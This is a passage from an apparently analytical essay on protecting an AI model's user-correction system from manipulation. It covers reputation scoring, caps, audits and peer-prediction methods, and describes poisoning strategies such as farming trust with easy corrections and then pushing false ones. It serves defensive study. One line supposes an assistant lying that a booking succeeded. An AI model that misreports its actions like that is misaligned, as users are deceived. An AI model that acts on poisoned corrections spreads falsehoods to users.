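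The operator would also have trouble finding these users. A person who rewards bad advice about drugs may be excellent at correcting train times, so a score based on factual corrections would not identify them. In the booking setting, no user can see that the booking failed, so all of them are fooled and differences in reliability don't matter. Waiting to see whether a ticket arrives would expose the lie. If the operator did identify vulnerable users and ignore their ratings, it would also ignore their justified complaints.

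### Harsher penalties and narrower scores

The most obvious defence against users who build up a high score and then exploit it is to make scores fall faster than they rise. The table compares the user who had 50 corrections confirmed and then 10 rejected with an honest user who was right in 36 of 60 cases, spread evenly over time.

| Scoring rule | Manipulator | Honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(3, 17), every verdict counts once | 0.66 | 0.49 |
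| Each rejection counts five times | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Only the last 20 verdicts count | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Counting rejections five times lowers the manipulator's score, but it lowers the honest user's score more, because the honest user makes more mistakes. The score also no longer estimates how often the user is right, so the operator can't turn it into a weight with Bayes' rule. Using only recent verdicts ranks the two users correctly, but it makes everybody's score less precise, and the manipulator can return to the maximum of 0.58 with 20 more easy corrections.

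It is better to stop easy corrections from earning general trust. If the operator scores spelling and hotel closures separately, the user's 50 spelling corrections leave their hotel score at 0.15. Giving less credit for easy corrections is not enough, because small credits add up. Suppose 10 percent of users are experts, who are right about spelling 95 percent of the time, while everyone else is right 90 percent of the time. One confirmed correction is weak evidence of expertise, but 50 in a row raise the probability that the user is an expert from 10 to 62 percent. The drawback of separate scores, as described earlier, is that each rests on less data.

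Limits can also depend on the stakes. A high score could move a correction up the review queue, but a correction to an answer about medicine or a business closure would still need a check before it took effect. The check would also delay valid corrections on those subjects.

### Caps and the burden on newcomers

Fang and colleagues' defences limit how far any one worker can move the result, and an operator can do the same by capping weights. If no correction can multiply the odds of an error by more than 10, the account with 50 easy corrections can raise the probability of an error from 5 percent to only 34 percent, instead of 76 percent. Two independent users whose corrections both carry the maximum weight would together raise it to 84 percent.

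The cap also applies to the honest user with 30 right corrections out of 40 and to the verified immigration adviser. Without it, a single correction from either of them would make an error more likely than not. With it, a second person has to notice the same mistake, which may never happen with a rare question. The cap should be high enough that few people reach it, unlike the one in Beskorovainyi's points system.

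A cap per account does nothing about people with several accounts. If the operator treats accounts as independent, four new ones have more combined weight than one account with 50 confirmed corrections. Operators may want to limit newcomers as a group or ignore them until they have proved reliable, but both rules hurt honest newcomers. For example, if all new accounts together can multiply the odds by at most 10, two of them reach the limit, so thirty people who each write in for the first time because a fee has changed would count no more than two.

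Suppose instead that the operator ignores users until five of their corrections have proved right, and checks a random 5 percent of corrections. An honest newcomer who is right 60 percent of the time needs about eight checked corrections, which means sending about 167 over 14 years at one a month. A manipulator who chooses claims that software checks automatically needs only five corrections. In a collection like WildChat, where nearly everyone is a newcomer, the rule would discard almost all the valid corrections to keep out a few false ones.

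Friedman and Resnick's result suggests that some such burden on newcomers is unavoidable while new identities are easy to create. But the players in their model can judge each other only by reputation, whereas an operator can check the correction itself. Asking newcomers for a source takes an honest user a minute and gives staff something to check the correction against. Requiring a phone number or a paid subscription makes new accounts more expensive, but it excludes people who can't or won't meet the requirement.

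### Audits and secrecy

Random audits also deter manipulation, but only if the penalty is large. Let q be the share of corrections that staff check, G the manipulator's gain from a false correction that gets through and L the loss when staff catch one. Lying pays if

(1 − q)G > qL

If staff audit 5 percent of corrections, the loss from being caught has to be at least 19 times the gain from an undetected lie to make lying unprofitable. A manipulator can't lose more than the effort of building up another account, and making 50 spelling corrections takes very little effort. Staff should therefore check a larger share of the corrections that would have the most effect, including any that would change an answer because of one person's score. This leaves less time for checking newcomers.

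Keeping the scores secret makes it harder for attackers to know when an account has earned enough trust to use. Miao and colleagues' attack also became less effective when the attackers knew fewer of the other workers' answers. But *Blackbox Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* describes attacks that work without knowledge of how the operator combines the answers. Attackers also need no inside knowledge to answer honestly on everything except the target. In Tahmasebian and colleagues' tests, when there were few attackers, this strategy did more damage to the targeted questions than a mathematically optimised attack.

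Secrecy also harms honest users, who can't challenge a wrong judgment they never see. If users can see their own scores, the operator can still keep secret which corrections it will check, as Space Warps did with its test images.

### Rewarding honest reports without an answer key

Tian and colleagues mention two methods, peer prediction and Bayesian truth serum, that reward people for honest reports when nobody knows the right answer. The reward could be money or an increase in the user's score.

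Peer prediction compares one user's report with another's but doesn't simply reward agreement. Suppose 5 percent of the assistant's answers are wrong, and each user who looks into an answer judges it correctly 80 percent of the time. A user who concludes that an answer is wrong should still expect a 70 percent chance that the next user will call it right, because most answers are right. If the operator rewarded agreement, this user would do better not to report the error.

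Under peer prediction, the operator turns a user's report into a forecast of what the next user will say and awards points for the forecast's accuracy. A report of "wrong" becomes a forecast that the next user has a 30 percent chance of saying "wrong", and a report of "right" lowers that chance to 21 percent. Suppose the score is 2 points plus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the next user's actual report. A user who believes the answer is wrong then earns 1.39 points on average by saying so and 1.36 by lying.

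The difference is tiny, and it exists only if the other user is honest. If all users agree to mark every answer right without checking it, each earns 1.77 points, while honest users earn 1.47 on average. The method therefore rewards coordination that the operator is trying to prevent.

Bayesian truth serum asks each user for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 30 percent of users say a fee is £45 when the average prediction was 15 percent, and 70 percent say £40 when the prediction was 85 percent. The £45 answer scores log(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, and the £40 answer scores log(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. The full method also rewards accurate predictions. It could let groups like the islanders, who know that most people will give the mainland answer, say what they believe without losing points. But it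 needs many people to answer the same question, and most corrections are each volunteered by one person.

Both methods reward people for saying what they believe, even if it is wrong. The four users who read last year's notice would honestly report Monday and collect their points. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. Payments are also least useful against the most determined manipulators. The hotel owner, for example, would happily give up the points to get the assistant to say that the rival has closed.
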